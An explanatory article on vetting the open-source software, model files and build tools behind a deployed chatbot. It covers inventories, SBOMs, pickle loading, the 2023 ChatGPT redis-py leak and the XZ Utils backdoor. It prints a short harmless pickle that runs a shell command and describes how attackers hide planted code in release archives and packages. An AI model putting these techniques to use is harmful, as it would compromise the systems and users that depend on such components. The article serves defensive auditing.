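# Open-source components in deployed AI systems and the hidden behaviour they can carry

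## What a deployed AI system is built from and how code comes to hide behaviour

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, and AI products depend heavily on it. A company that puts a chatbot on its website writes only a small part of the code that runs when a customer types a question. The rest comes from volunteers, universities, chip makers and other companies, who wrote it for their own purposes and may since have lost interest in it. A component is any piece of outside software that a team builds into its system, whether a library, a copied file, a tool or the code that accompanies a model.

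Hidden behaviour is anything a component does that its adopter doesn't know about, from password-stealing code that someone slipped into an update to an accidental bug that appears only under heavy load. Vetting components means finding such behaviour before users do, or at least limiting the harm. Security engineers and auditors usually do this work, but in small firms it falls to whoever set up the server. They first need to know what the system consists of.

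### The layers of one chatbot

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot behind a web service. A customer's question goes from the web page to the shop's server, which passes it to a language model running on graphics processors (GPUs), and the answer comes back the same way. The shop uses a freely available model and runs it with vLLM, an open-source inference server, which is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it.

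The lowest layer of software is the operating system, with its libraries and the GPU driver. According to an answer in *Which software components vLLM inference needs*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, an administrator starting from a clean Linux machine has to install the NVIDIA driver, Docker, and a toolkit that gives Docker access to the GPU. Docker runs programs from images, which are files that contain a program and what it needs to run. vLLM's image contains Python, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, PyTorch (the library that does the model's arithmetic) and vLLM's other dependencies. The administrator therefore chooses three components by hand and accepts the others as the image supplies them.

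Python packages are the next component. A package is code in a standard form, with a name and a version number, that an installer such as pip can fetch from a package registry. A registry is a public download service, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The Python Packaging User Guide distinguishes a project, whose name must be unique on the registry, from its releases, its successive versions. A release may contain a source distribution and one or more wheels, which are pre-built files that can include compiled machine code. By default, pip uses a wheel if one is available.

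vLLM is itself such a package. The registry record for vLLM (2026) version 0.21.0, released on 15 May 2026, names 69 dependencies, a dependency being a component that a program needs in order to run. They include torch (PyTorch), transformers (Hugging Face's library for defining and loading models), fastapi for web requests, pyzmq for messages between processes and pillow for images. Sixteen of the 69 come with an exact version number. Another 22 come with no version rule at all, so the installer may take whatever release is newest that day, and the remaining 31 have a minimum or a range. Each can have dependencies of its own, which are transitive dependencies from the shop's point of view. Nobody at the registry vouches for any of this. A notice on vLLM's current PyPI page explains that PyPI distributes packages and does not audit them, although its staff and outside researchers try to find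 and remove malicious ones.

The model arrives separately, usually from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of the pickle file format, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. The download contains the weights (the numbers that training produced), some configuration, and sometimes Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code of this sort in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Of the models with custom code, 64.4% generate text, which is the kind a chatbot needs.

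Models need such code when their design is new. A standard library can rebuild a standard model from its configuration, but a new method of tracking word positions, for example, exists only in its inventors' Python, and without that file every user would have to rewrite it. To load such a model with the transformers library, the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the model author's Python then runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Hugging Face advises users to check these files first and to pin the model to a specific revision, so that they don't unknowingly load later changes to the repository.

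The option protects users only if the code enforces it correctly. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in 2026 that one loading function in transformers 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 downloaded a model's Python file to disk before checking for consent. GitLab's advisory database records a worse flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 5.3.0, that let a model bypass the option and run code. The vLLM release of May 2026 accepts transformers 4.56.0, which is in the range CERT/CC lists. Developers write version rules to record which releases work together, so a vetter cannot rely on them to show that a release is safe.

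If the chatbot can look up an order or start a refund, it uses agent tools, which are programs the model can call. Some of these are also downloaded. Hugging Face's policy, for example, mentions remote tools that its agent framework can fetch. vLLM's dependency list includes mcp, a package for a common standard that connects models to tools. It is one of the 22 dependencies without a version rule. The last components are the build tools, which are the compilers, installers and scripts that assemble everything else. Most of them run before the chatbot goes into service, but they determine what ends up in the files that run.

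### Four ways in

Outside code enters these layers by four routes, which differ mainly in the record they leave behind. Installing a package as a dependency leaves the best record, because the project declares the package's name, the installer fetches a numbered release, and anyone can later use the installer to list what is there. That list can still be long. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 388 different packages from outside Python's standard library. Counting the standard library too, 60.1% of the packages appeared only once.

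Bundling places one component inside the package of another. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces one case. The Python package igraph needs libxml2, a C library for reading XML files. When igraph's developers build a wheel, their script installs libxml2 from a Red Hat distribution of Linux. A tool called auditwheel then copies the library into the wheel and adjusts igraph's references to point at the copy, which lets the wheel run on many kinds of Linux. A Debian user who installs scppin, a package that depends on igraph, therefore also gets Red Hat's libxml2. Updating Debian's own libxml2 does not change the copy inside igraph, which contained a known security flaw, CVE-2025-6021. Only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI, about 2%, bundle libraries this way, but they affect 28% of PyPI through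 transitive dependencies.

A simpler way to reuse code is to copy a file or function from another project into the team's own. The copy is called vendored code. Installers cannot list it because they did not install it, and it often loses its version number. When the original project, known as the upstream project, fixes a mistake, the fix does not reach the copy unless somebody remembers that the copy exists. One insecure routine for receiving messages spread among several inference servers this way.

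A fork is a separately maintained copy of a whole project, usually with changes. Teams fork an inference server to support unusual hardware or to add a feature the upstream developers have declined. They must then carry over every upstream fix themselves, and it can be hard to keep up. A team that forked vLLM at version 0.14.0, released on 20 January 2026, was fourteen releases behind by 15 May. Model repositories can be forked too, and Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could download a sound model, alter its Python files, and upload the result as an enhanced version.

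### How loading a file can run code

Model files need no accompanying Python to be able to run commands. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, gives them that ability, and the Python documentation's *pickle* page opens with a warning to load only data that one trusts. Further down the same page is a harmless demonstration. This is a complete pickle file, with `\n` standing for a line break:

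`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

Loading the pickle file prints "hello world". A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python's loader carries them out in order. The initial `c` imports the function `system` from the module `os`, which runs a command as if typed into a terminal. `S` introduces a piece of text, and the opening bracket and the `t` make that text the function's argument. `R` calls the function, and the full stop ends the file. This file is harmless because `echo` only repeats what follows it, but any other command in its place would also run, with the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

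The calling instruction has a legitimate use, because some objects cannot be rebuilt from stored values alone. A class for such objects can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function for the loader to call and the arguments to pass to it. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so the file above contains no program, only the name of one already on the machine.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes pickle as a code-based format. Data-based formats such as Safetensors and GGUF restrict a file to values in a fixed layout, which leaves much less room for hidden code, and they have become much more common. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of open models were in pickle form in 2023, whereas Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two counts cover different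 sets of models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But *PickleFuzzer* also cites a measurement in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The recent pickle files include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular draws 7.2 million downloads a month, so pickle files are probably not unusual for a vetter to find.

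### Four sources of hidden behaviour

Planted code is code that someone adds deliberately to do harm or give secret access. Planted code that gives secret access is called a backdoor. Besides the altered fork, Siddiq and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a trusted maintainer's account and one who tampers with files on their way to the user. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many different models. Attackers try to hide planted code, for instance by changing the published package but not the public source. Reading the source then won't expose the code, and neither will a search for known flaws until someone has discovered the attack. Comparing a package with its source, or a release with the previous one, can reveal it.

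A dormant feature is working code that normal use does not exercise but that some input or setting can switch on. Both `trust_remote_code` and pickle's calling instruction are examples. Both are documented, but the adopter does not know that the feature is there or that an outsider can trigger it. Comparison with the source does not reveal it, because the source contains the feature too, and ordinary tests miss it by definition. Somebody has to read the code and the settings to work out which parts are reachable, meaning that the running system can execute them. Siddiq and colleagues did this for model code. They judged that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and set aside the others, which included old files and utilities that loading never uses.

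Faults are unintentional and nobody hides them, so the easiest check, comparing the versions in use with the list of CVEs, finds many of them. Liu and colleagues found that 75.8% of model repositories with a dependency file listed at least one vulnerable version, though those repositories date from 2021 on average and a product team may keep its dependencies more up to date. But the check only finds faults that somebody has reported. In the same study, half of the faults went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Until a fault is disclosed, it can be found only through testing or when something goes wrong.

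The last source of hidden behaviour is assumptions that no longer hold. Code can be safe under the conditions it was written for and become dangerous when those conditions change. Pickle is again an example. It is a reasonable way for a program to save its own objects and read them back, provided the reader trusts the data, which was easy to ensure in that setting. Then strangers began using it to exchange models through model hubs. A package with this problem matches its source code, and it may have no CVE because it behaves as documented. To find the problem, a vetter has to write down what the code assumes and check whether those assumptions hold in its present use. A clean result from any one of these checks is therefore weak evidence about the other three sources.

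### The ChatGPT incident of 20 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source Python library, and no attacker was involved. OpenAI used the library to communicate with Redis, a data store that served as a cache so that its server did not have to query the main database for every request.

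OpenAI published an explanation later that week. The server keeps a pool of open connections to Redis. To fetch data, it takes a connection, sends a request, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool. Replies come back in the order of the requests, so this is safe only if every sender reads its own reply. If the server cancels a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the connection goes back to the pool with the reply still in it. The next request to use that connection, perhaps for another customer, gets that reply instead of its own. Usually the reply was the wrong type of data and the user saw an error. Occasionally the type matched, and the server treated another person's data as a valid result.

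Three days before the outage, *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), a public report to the redis-py maintainers, had demonstrated this with a short script. The script stores "foo" under the key foo and "bar" under the key bar. It requests foo, cancels after a millisecond, then requests bar and receives "foo". A routine test of the connection then fails, and a new request for foo returns "PONG", Redis's reply to the test. After the cancellation, each request receives the reply to the previous one.

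An earlier warning came in December 2022, when a developer writing as ikonst opened *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection* and called it fundamentally unsafe to keep using a connection after this kind of interruption. ikonst pointed to a previous redis-py change that seemed to conflict with this advice. The change concerned a mode in which Redis pushes messages to listeners. Keeping the connection open made sense in that mode, because closing it could lose messages and each message is labelled by type, but not for ordinary requests, whose replies have no such label. The maintainers eventually reverted the change.

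At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI's engineers triggered the fault with a server change that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning the wrong data. Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI also found that payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. might have been visible to others: name, email address, payment address, card type, the last four digits of the card number and its expiry date. Full card numbers were never exposed. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong subscribers, and the page for managing a subscription could show someone else's details. Because a person had to open such an email or visit that page to see the data, OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen.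 It could not rule out a few cases before 20 March.

The repair took two attempts. OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch, and version 4.5.3 of redis-py followed within days. But drago-balto could still reproduce the leak, and reported in redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* that the new release protected only pipelined commands, which programs send in batches. This time drago-balto's script came with a small relay that delayed traffic by a tenth of a second, so anyone could trigger the fault at will on one machine. Version 4.5.4 fixed the remaining leak. OpenAI had described the fault as limited to the library's client for Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several Redis servers, but drago-balto's scripts produced it with the ordinary client.

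A team that relied on CVE matching would have learned of the fault in redis-py late. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), the entry for the first repair, is dated 26 March, nine days after drago-balto's report and six days after the outage. It rates the severity as low (3.7). OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-28859* covers the incomplete repair separately. OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which would have stopped the leak even if no one had known about the fault.

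## Listing every component, including bundled and copied code

A team that doesn't know it runs redis-py has no reason to read bug reports about it, so vetting begins with an inventory of every component in the system, with its version and origin. No single file or command gives the full inventory, so a vetter has to check several places, each of which holds components missing from the earlier ones. This section uses the inference server behind the shop's chatbot as its example because enough of the server's contents are public to give numbers for most of the steps.

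### From declared dependencies to installed packages

The quickest step is to read the project's declared dependencies, which Python projects often list in `requirements.txt` or `setup.py`. vLLM 0.21.0 declares 69, but this list covers only direct dependencies and does not specify an exact version for 53 of them.

Resolving the list adds the transitive dependencies. The installer picks a release of each package that satisfies the version rules, reads that release's declared dependencies, and repeats this until it finds no new packages. The result can change from day to day, so a lock file fixes one result by recording the exact version and cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of every package.

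The running machine can still differ from the lock file. Someone may have installed a package by hand, and Python's tools don't cover the operating system's own packages. The next step is therefore to list what is installed, using `pip list` for Python packages and, on Ubuntu or Debian, `dpkg -l` for system packages.

NVIDIA publishes such a list for the container image in which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA's *Package Index* has 170 Python entries and 195 Ubuntu packages. The image contains 52 of the 69 dependencies that vLLM 0.21.0 declares, so although it is not a build of vLLM 0.21.0, it gives a fair idea of how the list grows from 69 entries to 365. vLLM does not declare 114 of the Python packages. The Ubuntu packages include two compilers and openssh-server, which lets people log in to a machine remotely. A chatbot doesn't need remote login to answer questions, so a vetter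 would want to know why openssh-server is there.

Even this index has no entry for torch, although it lists torchvision and torchaudio, which require torch to run. A supplier's list can't replace running the commands on the machine itself.

### Libraries inside binary packages

An installed-package list has one line for Pillow, an image-processing library. In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) found compiled libraries from other projects inside an installed copy, including liblzma, libpng, libjpeg, libbrotli and libwebp. Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, then ran two common scanners, OSV-Scanner and Syft, and both reported only the Python packages. The security firm Endor Labs coined the term "phantom dependency" in 2023 for components like these, which no package metadata mentions.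 NVIDIA's index lists Ubuntu's own copies of liblzma and libbrotli, but has no entries for libpng, libjpeg or libwebp. If the image uses the usual Pillow wheel, it contains two copies each of liblzma and libbrotli, and the other three libraries are present but unlisted.

The missing entries matter when someone finds a flaw in one of the libraries. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, that they could also reach through Pillow. Users who didn't know that Pillow contained libwebp had no reason to update Pillow. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar case with FreeType, a font library. Pillow releases up to 11.1.0 contain a copy of FreeType with the flaw CVE-2025-27363. Of the 16,511 packages that depend on Pillow, 3,424 require one of those releases, though only 104 of these can reach the flawed function from their own code. NVIDIA's image has Pillow 11.3.0, which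 is not affected by this flaw, but a vetter would have to know that Pillow contains FreeType before thinking to check.

A wheel is a zip archive, so anyone can unpack it and inspect its files. The auditwheel tool puts the libraries it copies in a directory whose name ends in `.libs`. Larson found such directories in 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages, and treats that count as a lower bound. Alexopoulos and colleagues' figures also suggest an undercount, because only 881 of the 1,878 packages they studied use auditwheel. The others copy libraries with their own scripts, so a thorough search has to look for compiled library files in every directory. Finding a library doesn't always reveal its version. Of the 50 libraries that packages bundle most often, 66% store their version in a form that a text search can't pick out, and another 10% don't store it at all.

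A file search also misses any library that a compiler has merged into a larger file, which programmers call static linking. For example, vLLM has used OpenCV to read video, and a developer, rdwj (2026), reported in a proposed change to vLLM that OpenCV's wheel contains a statically linked copy of OpenSSL 1.1.1k, an old version of a cryptography library. On machines that enforce FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic software, the old copy fails a self-test and vLLM crashes at startup. rdwj proposed making OpenCV optional, but vLLM 0.21.0, released three weeks later, still declares it as a dependency. The wheel also contains its own copy of the video decoder FFmpeg, according to NVIDIA's *additional media decoders* page. NVIDIA's index lists Ubuntu's OpenSSL at version 3.0.13. Adding OpenCV to a machine with that version would give it a second copy of OpenSSL, which Ubuntu's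 updates would not reach.

### Copied files, models and build tools

Copied source files need a different search. Useful signs are directories with names like `vendor` or `third_party`, copyright notices from other projects, and comments that link to an original. Some Python projects use a tool called vendoring, which leaves a `vendor.txt` file. Larson found this file in only 11 of the top 5,000 packages, but the 11 include pip and setuptools, and people install the 11 more than 50 billion times a month in total. Vendored code probably explains why four Python packages appear in two versions each in NVIDIA's index. pip keeps one version of a package in an environment, so the second copies most likely sit inside another package such as setuptools. Code that somebody pasted in by hand may have no label at all, and tracing its origin is a separate task.

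These searches all miss models. A program usually refers to a model by name in an ordinary line of code, and a library downloads it when the program starts, so package tools don't treat it as a dependency. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, mostly for unsafe file formats or suspicious operations. It found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) in the code of at least one project, and more than 21,000 mentions in over 5,000 repositories. One flagged model, a small classifier with 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories, and five of those distribute container images with the model inside. A flag doesn't prove that a model is harmful, and some of the code may never run, but a vetter can use the same method to search the team's own code for model names.

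Packages can also bring in models. Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in 185 of the packages they traced. For each model, the inventory should list the repository, the exact revision, the weight files with their formats and hashes, any Python files, and whether the loading code turns on `trust_remote_code`. If the model was fine-tuned (trained further for a new purpose), the inventory should also name the original, because a derived model can inherit the original's unsafe files. Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 models derived from flagged ones.

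The last entries are build tools. NVIDIA's image contains several, including gcc 13.3.0 and setuptools 78.1.1, so the installed-package list covers those. It does not cover the tools that other people used to build the wheels. These are worth recording too because, as Alexopoulos and colleagues point out, some projects still build wheels in manylinux2014, an image based on CentOS 7 Linux. CentOS 7 stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024, so a wheel from this year can contain libraries with flaws that other distributions fixed long ago. A project's build configuration is often public, so the image is easy to look up.

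### What an SBOM holds and how tools make one

Other programs need to read the inventory, for example to compare it with newly published CVEs. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. In 2021, after an executive order required SBOMs in US federal purchasing, a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), set seven minimum fields for each one. An entry for the Pillow package in NVIDIA's image might look like this:

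| Field | Entry for Pillow |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | the Pillow project |
| Component name | pillow |
| Version | 11.3.0 |
| Other unique identifier | `pkg:pypi/pillow@11.3.0` |
| Dependency relationship | the inference server depends on it |
| Author of the SBOM data | the person or tool that made the list |
| Timestamp | the date and time of the list |

The identifier combines the registry, name and version in one string, so that a program can look up the right "pillow". Most SBOMs use either the SPDX or the CycloneDX format. Both describe packages, licences and the links between them. SPDX also has optional sections for single files and snippets of code, where copied code can be listed if somebody has found it.

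*sbom-unifier* (2026), which proposes a way to merge the output of several tools, groups SBOMs by the stage they describe (design, source, build or runtime) and reports that teams mostly use source SBOMs. A source SBOM comes from the project's own files, so on its own it covers the first steps of the inventory. GitHub's built-in generator produces one from dependency files and lock files. Syft and Trivy can also read a finished container image, including the operating system's packages.

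Some SBOM generators run other people's code while making the inventory. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), a comparison of generators, describes how Microsoft's SBOM Tool lets pip resolve the dependencies and, in some older projects, executes `setup.py`. The project's developers wrote that program, and any code planted in it would run on the machine that makes the inventory. A vetter should therefore make SBOMs on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

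PEP 770, a Python standard that Larson wrote, lets a package carry an SBOM of its own contents, including bundled libraries. Larson rebuilt Pillow with a version of auditwheel that writes such a file, and a scanner then detected the bundled libraries it had missed before. More than 300 projects adopted the standard within months of its acceptance in April 2025, according to Larson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*. These SBOMs can still be incomplete. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that auditwheel lists only libraries that it copies from operating-system packages and leaves out those that a project compiles from source.

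Extensions for AI systems add the model itself to the list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) describes a generator from OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security. Given the name of a Hugging Face model, the tool collects its licence, configuration, external links and model card, which is the publisher's description, and writes them to a CycloneDX file that lists the model as a component. Most of this information comes from the publisher, so a sparse model page gives a sparse file. The study checked each file for valid syntax and the expected fields, but a file can pass and still contain false information. An AI bill of materials made this way describes the model and not the software that serves it, so the shop would also need an ordinary SBOM for its server.

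### How accurate generated SBOMs are

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) used GitHub's generator and three others to produce SBOMs for 10,000 popular GitHub repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. GitHub's SBOMs all left out the supplier, so none had all seven NTIA fields. The gaps in the component lists are more serious for someone looking for hidden behaviour. GitHub's generator listed transitive dependencies only where the parent package had a version, and how often it gave versions depended heavily on the language.

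Checking GitHub's SBOMs turned up more known vulnerabilities than checking the other generators' did in nearly every language. Syft and Trivy often left out the exact version, which is needed to tell whether a flaw applies. This is partly because projects often don't state versions themselves. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of the dependencies it detected had no explicit version. It also found that every generator it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences, and concluded that the output was not yet reliable enough for other tools to build on.

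SBOM tools can make several other kinds of error. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that tools mishandle Poetry and Pipenv, two Python package managers with their own file formats, and list packages that a project declares but never uses. Version numbers can also mislead tools. NVIDIA's index gives Ubuntu's liblzma package the version `5.6.1+really5.4.5`, which means it contains release 5.4.5. A tool that ignored everything after the plus sign would raise a false alarm, because an attacker had planted a backdoor in release 5.6.1. Attackers can also cause errors on purpose. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research on parser confusion, in which an attacker writes a dependency file that the SBOM tool and the installer read differently, so the installer fetches a package that the SBOM does not list.

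Developers disagree about how much effort SBOMs deserve. In the forum discussion of *PEP 770*, a maintainer of pure-Python projects that bundle nothing expected corporate users to request SBOMs anyway, and asked for a way to prevent this. The proposal's author replied that it was meant only to give build tools a place to record what went into a package, not to push SBOMs onto every project. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, because few packages bundle libraries, and an SBOM inside the others would add little to what their declared dependencies already show.

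SBOMs are most useful for packages that do bundle libraries. Linux distributions often repair a flaw in an old version without changing its main version number, so a scanner that checks only that number reports flaws that have already been fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four such scanners on compiled library files, and at most 32.9% of the flaws each one reported actually applied. An accurate SBOM would prevent many of these false alarms, and Larson reports that Fedora and Red Hat adopted PEP 770 for this reason. SBOMs also let a team find every system whose SBOM lists a given library within minutes of hearing about a flaw in it. If a system's SBOM doesn't list the library, the team still has to check, because the SBOM may be incomplete. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* cites a test of six SBOM generators on Java projects, which often missed critical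 dependencies or produced inaccurate lists.

### What inventories of AI projects have found

Liu and colleagues inventoried the packages used in 52 language-model repositories. They took 72 models from a literature review, kept those with code on GitHub, and added seven found through web searches. They then collected every `import` statement, the line that loads a package in a Python file, and found 482 packages, 94 of which belong to Python's standard library.

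Reading a project's import statements finds packages that it uses but doesn't declare. Many of these projects declared none, since only 33 had a dependency file (the paper elsewhere gives 30). But this method misses transitive dependencies, and the import name may differ from the package name. For example, code that uses OpenCV imports `cv2`, but the package is `opencv-python-headless`.

Of the 33 repositories with a dependency file, 25 (75.8%) listed a vulnerable version, but this figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They treated a rule such as "version 4 or later" as vulnerable if any release in that range had a flaw, even though an installer would usually pick the newest release, which may have a fix. Rules that name an exact version are stronger evidence, because the installer has to fetch that version, and 19.8% of these were vulnerable. The StarCoder model's repository,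 for instance, asked for transformers 4.28.1 and tqdm 4.65.0, both of which had known flaws. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 packages on PyPI, found that only 4,655, about 1.2%, explicitly require packages with known vulnerabilities. The two studies cover different software and count differently, so their percentages don't transfer to a particular product.

The median time from the first release with a flaw to the flaw's public disclosure was 56.2 months, but 632 of the 890 flaws were in just three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. None of these is among vLLM's declared dependencies, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a flaw in an inference server stays hidden. In 68.9% of cases a repaired release was out before disclosure, and in the rest the median delay after disclosure was 25 days. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability,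 though half of the version updates came within 11 days of the repaired release.

A more basic limit is that these repositories hold code that model developers published alongside their work, and a company that serves one of the models would probably run it with different software. The researchers also did not test whether the code calls the flawed functions. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this for ten flaws in bundled libraries. They found 39 popular Python packages whose latest release contained one of the flaws and could reach the flawed code. Together, these packages have 47 million downloads a month. Maintainers have fixed 26 of them.

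Listing only the Python packages in an AI product is not enough. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language-model software. The advisories covered 133 packages. PyPI accounted for 162 of the advisories and npm, the JavaScript registry, for 96, so a team that listed only its Python packages would have missed many of them. The researchers sorted the packages by hand because advisories have no field that marks a package as part of an AI system. They judged that 33 of the packages, which accounted for 35 advisories, had nothing to do with language models. A vetter who follows only news about AI vulnerabilities could overlook such packages, but matching every advisory against a full list of the product's packages would catch them.

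## Checking that a published package matches its source code

An inventory entry such as pillow 11.3.0 identifies the package on the server, and the project's page on PyPI usually links to a public repository. When pip installs a wheel, it downloads a file that somebody built and uploaded separately from that repository, so reading the code there is not a review of the installed package. Pohl, Novák and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their review of research on rebuilding packages, that registries accept these uploads without any verifiable link to the source code.

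A published package can come to differ from its source code at several points. Projects written in C often publish a release archive, a compressed file of source code that a maintainer prepares by hand or by script. This archive can contain files that are not in the repository. The build machine may also run an outsider's code. Attackers poisoned the build of ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, this way, and PyPI then distributed code that was not in the project's GitHub source. Anyone who holds a project's registry password or token can also upload a file unrelated to the repository. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 had no matching release in the project's repository.

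### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on most Linux machines. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructed how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of its releases. Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and useful ones after that. In 2022 two other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the work. Collin replied that ill health limited what was possible and that Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 built a release for the first time.

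Anyone vetting Tan at the start of 2024 would have found two years of good work. Collin later reviewed Tan's changes one by one on the project's site, Tukaani, and judged nearly all of those from before 2024 sound, some after small corrections.

On 23 February 2024 Tan added binary files containing most of a backdoor to the repository's test folder. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for its tests, so these did not stand out, and they did nothing by themselves. The next day Tan published the release archive for version 5.6.0. It included a build script, `build-to-host.m4`, with an extra line that put the backdoor into liblzma when a Linux distribution built its package. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that this line was in the release archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but not in the repository or the archives that GitHub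 automatically generates from it.

The script's absence from the repository was not suspicious in itself. The standard tools for building C projects add several such scripts when a maintainer makes an archive, and Collin's review says that leaving this one out of the repository was correct. A vetter who compared the archive with the repository would have seen it listed among legitimate extra files. Comparing the script with the standard copy would have revealed the extra line.

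The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins. OpenSSH's own sshd doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd to work with another system library that does. The backdoor could let an attacker run commands on the machine without logging in. When Debian withdrew 5.6.1, it published the older release as `5.6.1+really5.4.5`, which explains the odd version number in NVIDIA's image.

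The build script acted only on 64-bit x86 Linux, with particular build tools, and only during the build of a Debian or Red Hat-style package. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library, so anyone vetting the package should examine the file that the server runs.

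Freund found the backdoor by accident while investigating two problems on machines running a pre-release version of Debian. Ssh logins were using a lot of processor time, and valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting faults in liblzma. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the library and at first suspected Debian's package, but then found that the problem came from the original project. Freund told the distributions on 28 March and the public on 29 March, nearly five weeks after the release of 5.6.0. By then the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Red Hat's distributions had shown the valgrind errors as early as 4 March, but Tan published a supposed fix that Cox calls an effective misdirection. An unexplained slowdown or error after an update therefore deserves an explanation from someone other than the component's maintainer.

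### Hashes and signatures

The easiest check is to compare hashes. If the lock file records a package's hash, the installer can refuse any file that differs by even one byte. A match shows that the server has the same file the team had when it made the lock file, so the check would catch a damaged download or a file swapped later on a company's internal mirror. A match doesn't show that the file corresponds to the source code, because the registry computes the hash from whatever the uploader sent. Everyone who downloaded the xz 5.6.0 archive got the same backdoored file with the same hash.

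A signature proves that the holder of a particular private key approved a file. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement on the incident, says that Tan created and signed the bad archives, so anyone who checked the signatures would have found them valid. Signatures helped more afterwards, because Collin could state that any archive with Collin's own signature was Collin's work, which limited the search to Tan's releases. But signatures could not show which of those releases were safe. Collin's last release before the attack was 5.4.1, so even 5.4.5, the version Debian went back to, came from the period when Tan was making releases. Collin finished the review and published clean versions on 29 May.

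Checking a signature also requires knowing whose key to expect, which is difficult for a team with hundreds of packages. PyPI dropped support for PGP, the traditional signing system, and in November 2024 announced signed attestations in its place (PyPI, 2024). *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that worked with PyPI on the feature, lists the gains as ease of use, stronger cryptography, signatures the registry can check, and information about where a package came from.

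### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it lists the repository, the commit (one recorded state of the code), the workflow (the automated script that ran the build) and the date the attestation entered a public log.

An attacker who steals a registry password and uploads a file from a private computer cannot produce an attestation that names the real project's repository. But anyone can get a valid attestation for their own repository, so the vetter has to check that the attestation names the project's real one. A missing attestation is a warning only if the project normally provides one, and few projects do. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found attestations on the latest release of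 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

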